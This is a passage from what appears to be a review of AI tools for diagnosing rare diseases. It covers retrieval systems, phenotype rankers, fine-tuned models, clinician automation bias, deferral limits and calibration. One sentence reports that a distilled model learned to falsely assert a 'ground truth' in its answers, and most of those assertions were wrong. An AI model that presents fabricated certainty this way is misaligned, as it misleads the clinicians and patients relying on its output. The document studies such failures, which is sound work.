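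The 25.6% that Jiang and colleagues report for their own ranker on ultra-rare cases already includes a correction for shared publications, and a stricter correction lowered it to 5.2%. The ranker's higher score is slightly above that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on (22.4%), though the difference could be due to chance. Under the stricter correction, the ranker falls far behind DeepSeek and beats only the weaker small models. Reese and colleagues ran Exomiser with its standard profiles, so part of Exomiser's lead may have come from the same overlap. The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, since none of these corrections removes the papers from their training data.

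### When the findings come from ordinary records

Rankers also depend on well-coded findings. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, used software to extract HPO terms from 4,306 hospital records of patients with rare diseases. Exomiser then ranked the correct disease first only 5.7% of the time, compared with 23.2% on RareBench, where most cases contain only the key findings.

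In 2,368 of these records, the software identified at most one finding that exactly matched the profile of the patient's disease. The rest were either noise or information that the profile didn't contain. For patients with two to four exact matches, Exomiser's Recall@5 rose from about 13% to 37% when the researchers removed all other findings. Clinicians couldn't do this because it requires knowing the diagnosis, but it shows how much irrelevant findings can hurt a ranker.

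### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval gives a language model the same kind of reference material that a ranker uses. A typical system would handle the boy's case like this:

1. A program turns his story into a search query, either as HPO codes or as a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A search tool compares the query with stored disease descriptions or past cases.
3. The tool keeps the closest matches, perhaps the first five or thirty.
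4. The system adds them to the model's prompt.
5. The model reads them and ranks the possible diagnoses.

The first step fails if the program doesn't recognise "he's fine again once he slows down" as a second wind. The third fails if the description of McArdle disease ranks 31st and the tool keeps only the top 30. The last fails if the model reads the description and still diagnoses growing pains, which could happen if it gives base rates too much weight.

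The failure at the third step limits every later step. If the search finds the right disease for 70% of patients and the model can only reorder the search results, the model's Recall@1 can't exceed 70%. If the model ranks the right disease first for 60% of the patients whose disease the search found, its Recall@1 is 42%.

The 70% figure is realistic. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reorders 30 candidate diseases found by a search tool. The search missed the correct disease for 340 RareBench patients, 30% of the total. It did worst on 88 patients from a German clinic for autoimmune and rheumatic disease, missing the correct disease for 51% of them, because it works best for diseases with a single known gene. Another search tool, LIRICAL, had the correct disease in its top 30 for 183 of the 340, so using both tools would recover about half of the misses.

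Elmofty and Leser studied this limit in a 2026 paper, *When does retrieval beat direct LLM diagnosis in rare disease?*, and called such cases "non-retrievable". They found that the choice between retrieval and a model's own answer depends on whether the search covers the correct disease, according to the two papers by Jiang's group. On every benchmark they tested, each method solved cases that the other missed. A model that can add its own candidates to the retrieved ones avoids this limit, but it may also add common diagnoses such as growing pains.

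Sometimes the system can't find a diagnosis in its reference source. *NSIDDx* (2026) reports that only about 700 of the 3,562 diagnoses in CUPCase, a collection of unusual case reports, exactly match a name in the disease databases it used. Looser matching would find more, but a system that depends on exact names would miss most of these diagnoses.

Large gains from retrieval can also be misleading. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used retrieval to raise a small model's accuracy from 47.9% to 79.3% on descriptions of 121 rare diseases. But the knowledge base consisted of ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions, 90.1% of which were right, so the small model mostly had to find the matching answer and copy it. The researchers deliberately left ChatGPT-4o's mistakes in to test whether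 the model would follow what it retrieved. It repeated the retrieved main diagnosis 85.9% of the time, which suggests that the quality of the knowledge base can make such a model more or less accurate.

### DeepRare

DeepRare, published by Zhao and colleagues in *Nature* in February 2026, is the most elaborate of these systems. A central language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, coordinates the work and records what the system has found. Other components code the patient's findings, search the web and medical databases, look for similar patients among 67,795 stored cases, and run two older rare-disease programs. If DNA data are available, DeepRare also runs Exomiser.

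The central model uses all this to write a first list of rare diseases. It then looks up each one and checks whether it fits the patient. If it rules out every candidate, it searches again more widely. This second search directly guards against premature closure, at least among rare diseases.

Zhao and colleagues report an average Recall@1 of 57.2% from coded findings alone, compared with 33.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. That fits the meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, in which standalone models scored below the overall average. But DeepRare's accuracy varied widely:

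| Source of the cases | DeepRare, Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Matchmaker Exchange (40 published cases) | 78% |
| MyGene2 (146 cases shared by families and researchers) | 74% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai (975 patients) | 58% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare, a Boston hospital (1,875 patients) | 29% |

The Boston result may be the best guide to performance on messy hospital notes, but it could understate what DeepRare can do. GPT-4o selected these patients from their diagnosis codes, so, as in MIMIC-RD, some may have been admitted for something other than their rare disease.

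The scores on published cases could be too high. The researchers removed exact duplicates of the test cases from the stored cases, but related reports may have remained, and a web search might find the paper that a test case came from. The Xinhua patients' records were never public, so the 58% score on those patients is more convincing. But DeepRare could look up 4,845 earlier patients from the same hospital, and another hospital might not have such a collection.

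Retrieval and specialist tools help a lot. Across five public datasets, GPT-4o averaged 26.1% on its own and 54.7% inside DeepRare, where the choice of central model made little difference. Adding DNA data also raised DeepRare's Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1% on 168 Xinhua patients, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser with the same data.

Three specialists also reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare had left the correct disease out of its top five. Only 2.5% were mainly factual errors, and another 2.5% were errors in using the retrieved evidence. In 41%, DeepRare had weighed the findings wrongly, for example by relying on a common antibody result and neglecting a very low enzyme level that pointed to the right disease. In another 38.5%, it had named a disease that looks almost the same as the correct one. Once a system can look up facts, most of its remaining errors come from poor judgment or from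 findings that can't distinguish two diseases without a genetic test.

### Combining a model with a ranker

A simpler approach is to let a language model and a ranker work separately and then merge their lists. Jiang, Peng and colleagues give each disease a score based on its position in both:

score = w × 1/(rank in the ranker's list) + (1 − w) × 1/(rank in the model's list)

A disease missing from a list scores zero for that list. Suppose the ranker puts McArdle disease first and leaves out a muscular dystrophy, while the model puts the dystrophy first and McArdle disease fourth. With equal weights, McArdle disease scores 0.625 and the dystrophy 0.5. If the ranker's weight drops to 0.3, McArdle disease scores 0.475 and the dystrophy 0.7.

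A small neural network sets w for each patient. It considers how well the findings fit the leading candidates, whether the two lists agree and how much curated information exists about each disease. Using the corrected profiles, the researchers combined Phenomizer with eight open models in turn, and then with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the network had not seen in training:

| Combination | Phenomizer alone | Model alone | Combined |
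|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models (average) | 12.2% | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2% | 16.6% | 21.8% |

Combining the two methods helps because they make different mistakes. When Phenomizer was wrong, the language model still put the correct disease first 18.3% of the time. Of the correct combined diagnoses, 90.8% were in Phenomizer's top 100, where a doctor can see which findings matched.

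When the merged list moved a disease from outside Phenomizer's top 100 to first place, that disease was the correct diagnosis only 10.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for diseases that Phenomizer had ranked second to tenth. A diagnosis that comes only from the language model therefore deserves extra checking.

Merging helps on average, but not for every model. On 624 cases of metabolic disease, it raised average Recall@1 to 35.7%, from 15.5% for Phenomizer alone and 25.7% for the models alone. A fixed formula with no training did about as well (35.6%). But MedGemma-27B, the strongest model on these cases, fell from 46.0% alone to 41.8% after merging, because Phenomizer's list lowered its score.

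### Training a model on rare diseases

Developers can also put the knowledge into the model itself. Yang and colleagues trained RareSeek-R1, a model with 70 billion parameters, in two steps, and added retrieval as a third. They first used 149,341 texts on rare diseases, about a third of them hospital records, and then 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. The retrieval stage searches a network of links between genes, findings and diseases. The table shows Recall@1:

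| Cases | RareSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from other hospitals (283) | 71.9% | 57.8% | 4.6% |
| RareBench (1,197) | 39.2% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

RareSeek-R1 scored 68.4% on the full text of records from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 19.2% when given the extracted findings instead. Yang and colleagues argue that the full records contain clues that HPO codes miss, such as family history, scans and response to treatment. They also mention genetic findings, so the full-text score may partly reflect tests done after the first visit.

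Training also helps much less with diseases that the training data leave out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, developed a method called MINT. A program that can read both facial photographs and clinical notes picks the ten most likely and ten least likely diseases for each patient, and a small language model learns to prefer the likely ones. The researchers then tested the model on clinical notes written from Phenopacket Store cases:

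| Method | Recall@1, 72 diseases seen in training | Recall@1, 396 other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |
| Retrieval, same base model | 26.5% | 13.8% |

MINT was trained on only about 520 of the more than 6,000 rare diseases. It was far better than retrieval on the diseases it was trained on, but retrieval was about twice as accurate on the others. Training a model this way could therefore create another form of crowding out, with the rare diseases covered in training displacing the rest.

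*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern. A very small model was trained on reasoning written by a larger one that had been shown the correct answers. The small model was slightly more accurate than its teacher (19.6% against 15.5%), but the gain was mostly in diseases with more training cases. An earlier version had also learned from the teacher to state the "ground truth" in its answers. It did so in 34% of them, and 89% of those were wrong.

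More balanced training data might reduce the problem, as Chen and colleagues found with RaDaR. But about 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases appear in the literature each year, according to figures that Zhao and colleagues cite. Adding a profile of each one to a database is easier than retraining a model.

### Do these tools cure crowding out?

Retrieval and specialist tools mostly avoid the problem by excluding common diseases from the possible answers. DeepRare outputs a list of rare diseases. Jiang, Peng and colleagues convert each of the language model's answers to an entry in a catalogue of genetic disorders, which would probably exclude common illnesses.

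That is reasonable in a genetics clinic but not in a family doctor's office, where most boys with a second wind have growing pains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepRare is mainly for patients who already suspect a rare disease, and that non-specialists need a separate way to screen for one. They describe their own attempt at screening as simple.

Screening for rare diseases may matter more than the diagnostic tool used afterward. In the RareLens study, unaided physicians suspected a rare disease at the first visit in only 36.9% of the patients who had one. In its comparison with doctors, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first 64.4% of the time. If a tool that accurate were used only on the patients physicians suspected, about 24% of all the rare-disease patients would get the right first answer. A perfect tool would raise that to 36.9%. Using the imperfect tool on the 78.4% of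 rare-disease patients that RareLens flagged would raise it to about 50%. These are rough estimates because they combine results from different groups of patients and assume that the tool does equally well on everyone flagged.

None of the studies of rankers, DeepRare, RareSeek-R1, MINT, RareScale or merged lists tested them on an ordinary mix of common and rare diseases. The systems tested on mixed cases are RareAlert and RareLens, which flag possible rare diseases; MoBayes, which covers 49 diseases; and MeDxAgent. Of these, only MeDxAgent searches a medical database during an open-ended diagnosis, and the database contributed little of the system's overall gain.

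Solving the problem would require keeping common diseases on the list and weighing them correctly. A ranker that produces likelihood ratios could do this by combining them with base rates, as MoBayes does for its 49 diseases. But it would need profiles of everyday complaints such as growing pains and muscle strains, including how often each one causes each finding. Databases of hereditary disease aren't designed to supply these profiles.

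## Do clinicians catch the error?

Clinicians don't reliably catch the error. Doctors diagnose more rare diseases correctly when they can see a language model's suggestions. But in a study of rare blood diseases, they seldom improved on their own first answer when the model had missed the correct disease. No study seems to have tested what doctors do when a model names a common disease in place of a rare one.

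Human review is the usual safeguard against a model's mistakes. Its main weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes research in aviation, medicine and the military in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about, as doctors in a busy clinic do.

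Researchers often measure reliance on AI with two rates. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. The other is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

Neither rate covers cases in which the doctor and the model are both wrong. If the boy's doctor suspects growing pains and the model suggests them too, nothing prompts the doctor to reconsider. Crowding out may often affect patients this way, because doctors also miss rare diseases.

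### When the list leaves out the disease

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 158 unpublished admission records from a hospital in Chengdu, covering nine rare blood diseases. They removed any stated diagnosis but kept descriptions of scans and biopsies. The best model, o1-preview, included the correct disease among its ten suggestions for 70.3% of the records.

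They then recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels: doctors just out of residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed each of five cases three times, first from the record alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

The suggestions helped the two less experienced groups, whose scores afterwards did not differ significantly from the haematologists'. The haematologists had started with high scores and did not improve significantly. Reading the reasoning added no significant benefit for any group. With only seven physicians in each group, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

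Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" if it failed to give the correct diagnosis, whether or not the model favoured common diseases. The odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high when the output was biased as when it was not. After the physicians had read the model's reasoning, the odds were 54 times as high, so reading it did not remove the effect.

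Both figures are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 6 to 5,868 and 7 to 6,921. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is not. The study had only 140 physician-case pairs, and intervals this wide usually mean that one outcome hardly ever occurred in one of the groups. Here, probably few or no physicians improved after seeing biased output.

The result is also weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. A physician who starts with a wrong answer and then sees ten more wrong answers has no new reason to switch to the correct one, so staying wrong doesn't show that the model misled them. The odds ratios combine answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse, so they don't show how many physicians gave up a correct diagnosis.

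The physicians rated biased output as less useful, but only after the researchers had revealed the correct diagnosis. The low ratings therefore don't show that anyone had noticed the error in time.

The models in the study also tended to fail on the same cases as the doctors who had originally admitted the patients (a correlation of 0.57), which may matter more for human review. Those doctors' first diagnosis was neither correct nor in the right direction for 40.5% of the patients, and o1-preview missed 29.7%. The doctors and the model would both fail on about 12% of patients if their failures were unrelated, and on 29.7% if the model failed only where the doctors did. The correlation suggests that the true figure is somewhere in between, so a doctor's review would catch fewer errors than the doctor's accuracy alone would suggest.

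### A study in which nobody was misled

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. They asked 42 orthopaedic doctors to diagnose 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. Later the same day, the doctors diagnosed the cases again after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale. The researchers warned them that the suggestions could be wrong.

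| Doctors | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Claude's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 intermediate | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior | 58.7% | 83.3% |

Across 1,680 pairs of answers, 435 changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. But the doctors had few chances to be misled, because Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and most doctors in both groups had got those wrong on their own.

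In one of the four, a rare disorder that narrows the chest (asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy), Claude listed the correct disease as an alternative. Most of the senior doctors then chose it, although most had missed it before. This is the clearest example in these studies of doctors correcting a model's first answer, which they could do because the correct disease was on the list.

Doctors in the study also made the opposite mistake and rejected good advice. In 437 pairs, the doctor was wrong both times. At most 168 of these came from the four cases that Claude got wrong, so in at least 269, Claude's main diagnosis was correct and the doctor still gave a different answer. Strict scoring may explain some of these, since a label that was too broad counted as wrong. But even if a model correctly named McArdle disease for the boy, it would not help him if his doctor dismissed the diagnosis as too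 unlikely.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes a similar problem in general diagnosis. It cites a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

Because the orthopaedic doctors saw the same cases twice in one day, some of their improvement may have come from a second try. They also couldn't look anything up, so the study compares Claude with memory alone, not with the references a doctor would normally use.

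### More correct answers and more confident mistakes

The RaDaR trial avoids both problems because it randomly assigned doctors to search the internet either with the model or without any language model. Chen and colleagues enrolled 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 finished. The cases came from the records of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and the text stopped before the diagnosis or any test that would settle it.

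The gain in accuracy described earlier, from 28.0% to 49.4%, required no extra time, since both groups took just under four minutes per case. But the physicians who had used RaDaR were also much more confident in their wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 65.9% of their wrong answers, compared with 27.1% in the control group.

Combining these figures gives the share of all answers in each category:

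| Answer | Internet only (200 answers) | RaDaR and internet (180 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Wrong, lower confidence | 52.5% | 17.2% |

RaDaR therefore reduced the total number of errors but made confident errors more common. That could matter a great deal, because a confident doctor may stop looking for other diagnoses and skip the test or referral that an unsure doctor might order.

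The confidence analysis was exploratory, and the published results don't show how often the confident mistakes repeated a wrong suggestion from RaDaR. The trial therefore doesn't establish how well physicians resist the model's errors. Every case involved a rare disease, so the trial also can't measure false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients, asking for up to ten possible diseases at each visit. In 61% of cases, it listed the final diagnosis at least one visit before doctors first recorded suspecting it. Those patients would have been diagnosed sooner only if their doctors had picked the right disease from the list.

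### Explanations and citations can make errors more convincing

Seeing why a model chose a diagnosis doesn't seem to make doctors better at spotting its mistakes. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help the physicians in Chengdu, and *AI Consilium* describes an earlier experiment in which visual explanations failed to protect clinicians from a deliberately biased AI.

Citations may make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a retrieval system called CORA on 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

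In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

These numbers are small, and the physicians' trust in CORA may have affected their judgments of the sources as well as the reverse. Someone who already found the answer convincing might have read the sources more generously. Still, the boy's case illustrates the risk. A system could diagnose growing pains and cite an accurate page saying that they cause aching legs in children. The page would support the diagnosis without ruling out McArdle disease.

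Doctors can be much better at resisting an AI's errors when they can check the evidence themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance in lung pathology, where a pathologist can compare the AI's prediction with the tissue sample. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an error. A family doctor who knows little about McArdle disease has much less to check a diagnosis of growing pains against.

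### Hiding doubtful answers

Another option is to hide the model's answer when it is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the doctor. This is a form of deferral, and it assumes that doctors will then reason as they would have without the AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or any combination of these. An AI model, not a language model, scored each condition. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong score, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

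The table covers the conditions for which the AI was wrong or had its score hidden:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment missed | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the scores stopped the AI from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when they saw the wrong scores.

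Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it, and participants had to tick a box confirming that a hidden score didn't mean the condition was absent. The scores still displayed may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was also exploratory.

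The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice might have affected the comparison. The study also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would probably let some wrong scores through.

All three conditions are common, but the finding raises a concern about rare ones. If a model lists five common complaints for the boy and omits McArdle disease, his doctor might take the omission as evidence that he doesn't have it. A warning that the list is uncertain could have a similar effect unless it also includes what to check next.

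### Users can pick up a model's bias

Repeated use might also change what people expect before they see any advice. Von Felten and colleagues tested this on 46 members of the public, not clinicians. Participants decided whether fictional patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever, then saw an AI tool's advice and could change their answer. They judged 60 patients with each of two tools.

One tool had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned mostly from dengue cases (about 90%), so it named dengue too often. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, so this error is the reverse of a common diagnosis crowding out a rare one. The researchers chose the test cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

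| Tool | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 55% | 58% |
| Biased towards dengue | 12% | 75% |

Participants were better at resisting the biased tool's errors, but they also ignored most of its correct advice. Despite this distrust, its bias affected them. Its advice roughly doubled the odds of their choosing dengue over a cold. As the session went on, they chose dengue more often even before seeing the tool's advice on a patient.

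A tool that favoured common diseases might likewise make doctors slower to think of rare ones. That bias would be harder to notice, because the common diagnosis is usually correct. This is speculation, and the experiment is an imperfect guide to real clinics because its fictional patients came from a pool with equal numbers of each disease, which made dengue far more common than participants had been told.

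### Checking suggestions with a laboratory test

Review works better when it doesn't depend on a doctor's impression of the answer. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes such a process, which OpenAI researchers tested with Boston Children's Hospital and published in *NEJM AI*. The team gave the o3 Deep Research model the findings and filtered genetic data of 376 patients whose cases specialists had failed to solve. For each patient, the model had to propose a genetic cause and give the evidence for it.

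At least two team members reviewed each candidate against the criteria that clinical laboratories use for genetic variants. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if it met those criteria, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team reported it to the family. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, told ABC News that "a human has to review everything that the AI does" (*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, 2026).

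The result was 18 diagnoses in 376 cases (4.8%). Seven had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the team's records, so 11 were new (2.9%). The yield was 1% in cases of sudden unexpected death, 10% in children with neurodevelopmental conditions and 13% in patients with early psychosis (only 2 of 15).

One of the 18 was Kyra, whose muscle weakness first showed in karate class when she was nine. She learned shortly before her 28th birthday that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, an extremely rare muscle disease.

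The model took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News. But the researchers didn't measure how long the experts spent reviewing or how many wrong suggestions they had to reject. A hospital therefore can't tell from this study what the process would cost.

The process is also much better at catching a wrong suggestion than a missed disease, because a laboratory can refute a genetic diagnosis that the model proposes but can't test for one that nobody has thought of. The team ran the model twice on 57 neuromuscular cases with known diagnoses, and it was correct both times in only 45 of them. Some of the 358 patients who remain undiagnosed may therefore have a disease that the model could have found but didn't.

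These patients had also reached specialists who suspected a genetic disease and sequenced their DNA. The boy with aching legs would reach such specialists only if his family doctor first doubted that the boy had growing pains.

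## What should be checked before and after deployment?

Before adopting a diagnostic tool, a hospital should know the tool's accuracy on rare and common diseases separately, which diagnoses it gives instead when it misses a rare disease, and how many false alarms it raises. American, European and British rules don't appear to require results to be broken down by disease rarity. Monitoring after deployment can't easily supply this information, because a clinic might wait years to see one patient with a particular rare disease.

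### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Suppose again that 10,000 patients visit a clinic and 10 of them have a rare disease. A tool that never names a rare disease can still be right about the other 9,990, which gives it an accuracy of 99.9%. Real tools also make mistakes on common diseases, and these can easily drown out the rare ones. The figures for these two tools are invented:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
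|---|---|---|
| Correct among 9,990 patients with common diseases | 8,991 (90%) | 8,891 (89%) |
| Correct among 10 patients with rare diseases | 0 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.0% |

Tool A has the higher overall accuracy, but that figure doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. Tool B makes 100 more mistakes on common diseases but finds eight patients with rare diseases whom Tool A misses. If those 100 mistakes lead only to needless tests, and missing a rare disease is 50 times as bad as a needless test, the eight missed patients count for 400 and the needless tests for 100, so Tool B is the better choice. If the 100 mistakes are missed heart attacks, Tool A is the better choice.

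Testing only on rare diseases doesn't solve the problem, because "rare" covers a wide range of prevalence. Nguyen and colleagues found that diseases affecting fewer than 1 person per million make up 1.7% of the Chinese Rare Disease List and 52.8% of the Phenopacket Store. The best standalone model on the Chinese list scored 64.5%, while a different model was best on the Phenopacket Store, with 23.6%. A developer could choose whichever collection gives the higher score and truthfully call the result accuracy on rare diseases.

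### What a test before deployment should report

Nguyen and colleagues call for benchmarks that separate diseases by prevalence and for independent studies on new patients. None of the studies in their meta-analysis measured whether a model shortened the time to diagnosis, which is what patients would care about most.

A useful report would give accuracy for common, less rare and ultra-rare diseases, both per patient and per disease. Diseases of unknown prevalence need a separate row. In Jiang and colleagues' study, counting these diseases as less rare would have made them 57% of that group. This would have lowered the small models' accuracy on the group from about 40% to about 19%, hiding much of the drop on ultra-rare diseases.

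The report should also describe the cases, since collections with similar shares of ultra-rare diseases can differ a lot in difficulty.

A hospital could build a suitable test from its own records, using the first-visit notes of patients whom specialists later diagnosed with a rare disease and of patients who had the same complaints but a common condition. Chen and colleagues did the first half when they ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients. Rare diseases would be far more frequent in such a test than in the clinic, so the hospital should calculate the results for each group separately and then weight them by the clinic's real mix of patients.

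For each rare disease the tool misses, the report should give the diagnosis the tool named instead. A boy with McArdle disease would probably still reach a specialist if the tool named another inherited muscle disease, but not if it named growing pains.

Even a near miss can do harm. Jiang and colleagues examined the confident mistakes of their own phenotype ranker and found that 73% pointed to the right gene, so a genetic test would probably have corrected them. But in seven of 15 near misses, either the predicted or the actual disease was dominant and the other was recessive. A family given the wrong diagnosis could get the wrong advice about which relatives to test and the risk to future children.

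Evaluators should report how often the tool suggests a rare disease for patients with common ones, and how many tests those suggestions would lead to. Pairs of nearly identical cases, such as the boy's story with and without dark urine, would show whether the tool responds to the decisive finding.

These checks require more rare cases than most hospitals have. If a tool diagnoses 10 of 20 rare cases correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. With 50 of 100 correct, the range is still about 40% to 60%.

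### The ceiling on deferral

A hospital might accept a tool that is often wrong if the tool could flag its doubtful answers. The hospital could then use the tool's first answer only when confidence is high and pass the other cases to a person. Passing cases to a person is called deferral, and the share of cases not deferred is the tool's coverage.

Jiang and colleagues point out that deferral has a simple limit. Suppose there are N cases, the tool's first answer is correct in a fraction p of them, and the hospital endorses a fraction c. The endorsed group then contains cN cases. Even if the confidence score sorts the answers perfectly, that group can't contain more than the pN correct answers that exist. Therefore:

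accuracy on endorsed cases ≤ pN / cN = p / c

(If p/c is above 1, the limit is simply 100%.)

Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the small models on ultra-rare disease cases, and it got 4.6% of those cases right. At that rate, it would give 46 correct answers in 1,000 such cases. If the hospital endorsed the 100 answers the model was most confident in, at most 46 could be correct, so accuracy at 10% coverage can't exceed 46%. To reach even 50% accuracy, the hospital could endorse at most 9.2% of cases.

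Better calibration can't raise this ceiling, because a confidence score only sorts the answers a model has already given. The hospital would need a more accurate model or a lower target, or it could count a case as a success if the correct disease is among five answers. Llama-3.1-8B's ceiling would then rise to 84%, but a doctor would have to work through five diseases for each patient.

Real confidence scores fall well short of the ceiling. When Jiang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence to select 16% of the ultra-rare cases, 18% of its answers to those cases were correct, compared with a ceiling of about 26%. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence varied so little that the most confident group included 92% of cases, and only 5% of those answers were correct.

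DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 18.6% of ultra-rare cases with reasoning off, so its highest possible accuracy at 10% coverage is 100%. Its actual accuracy could be much lower.

### Confidence on ultra-rare diseases

The models were also badly overconfident. One way to measure this is to group a model's answers by stated confidence, compare the confidence with the accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the average gap was 42 percentage points on less rare diseases and 73 points on ultra-rare ones. It was right in about 4% of the ultra-rare cases, so its stated confidence in those cases probably averaged about 75%.

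A hospital could also use the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer to judge whether the answer is correct. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time on less rare diseases, but only 36% of the time on ultra-rare diseases. A hospital that tested this signal only on less rare diseases would conclude that it worked, and might then rely on it for patients with ultra-rare diseases, where it does worse than chance.

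Phenotype rankers can do better, but the choice of signal matters a lot. A ranker's top score partly reflects how many findings the doctor recorded, because a long list tends to match every disease better. The gap between the first and second candidates' scores removes this effect. Jiang and colleagues used the gap to select 10% of Exomiser's answers on ultra-rare cases, and 29.0% of those were correct, compared with 13.3% overall. The top score was useless for this because 228 cases tied.

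With the paper's own ranker, the gap selected 10% of cases with 81% accuracy. But accuracy fell to 12% under the strictest correction for overlap between the test cases and the disease profiles, so nobody knows how well the gap would work on new patients.

The gap between the top candidate and the others also doesn't show whether the correct disease is missing from the catalogue. If a boy has growing pains, a ranker that covers only genetic disorders could still put McArdle disease far ahead of every other candidate.

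Deferral may also exclude the patients who most need help. Jiang and colleagues sampled 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, and their ranker's gap marked none of them as confident, compared with 24.6% of patients with more than 15 findings. Yet the ranker's first answer was nearly as accurate for patients with one or two findings (19.4%) as for those with eight to eleven (24.0%). The boy with leg pain and a second wind would be in the group it never marks, as would many other patients on a first visit to a family doctor. His doctor might take the missing mark as a sign that he has nothing rare. Clinicians made a similar inference when Jabbour and colleagues hid an AI's scores.

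Proving that a threshold is safe can take a very large number of patients. Jiang and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would require about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, while the whole Phenopacket Store has 4,780. The number is high partly because their ranker's measured accuracy, 81%, was barely above the target. A 70% guarantee would take about 50 endorsed cases. Both estimates treat every case as independent, but several patients with the same disease provide less information than the same number with different diseases. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the 939 ultra-rare cases in their sample provided about as much information as 270 to 320 independent ones.

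### Better calibration in rheumatology

Newer models can be much better calibrated. In October 2026, *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues) tested several models on 52 difficult cases, most of them from published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. Each model chose from a list of 5 to 18 diagnoses and gave a probability for each.

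GPT-6 Sol wrote its probabilities as part of its answer. The other three models in the table return a probability for every option without writing any text:

| Model | Correct | Average probability given to its answer | Answers at 90% or higher | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.9% | 81% | 23 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63.5% | 70% | 22 | 95.5% |
| Jev 1.13 | 50.0% | 66% | 13 | 84.6% |
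| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40.4% | 73% | 15 | 73.3% |

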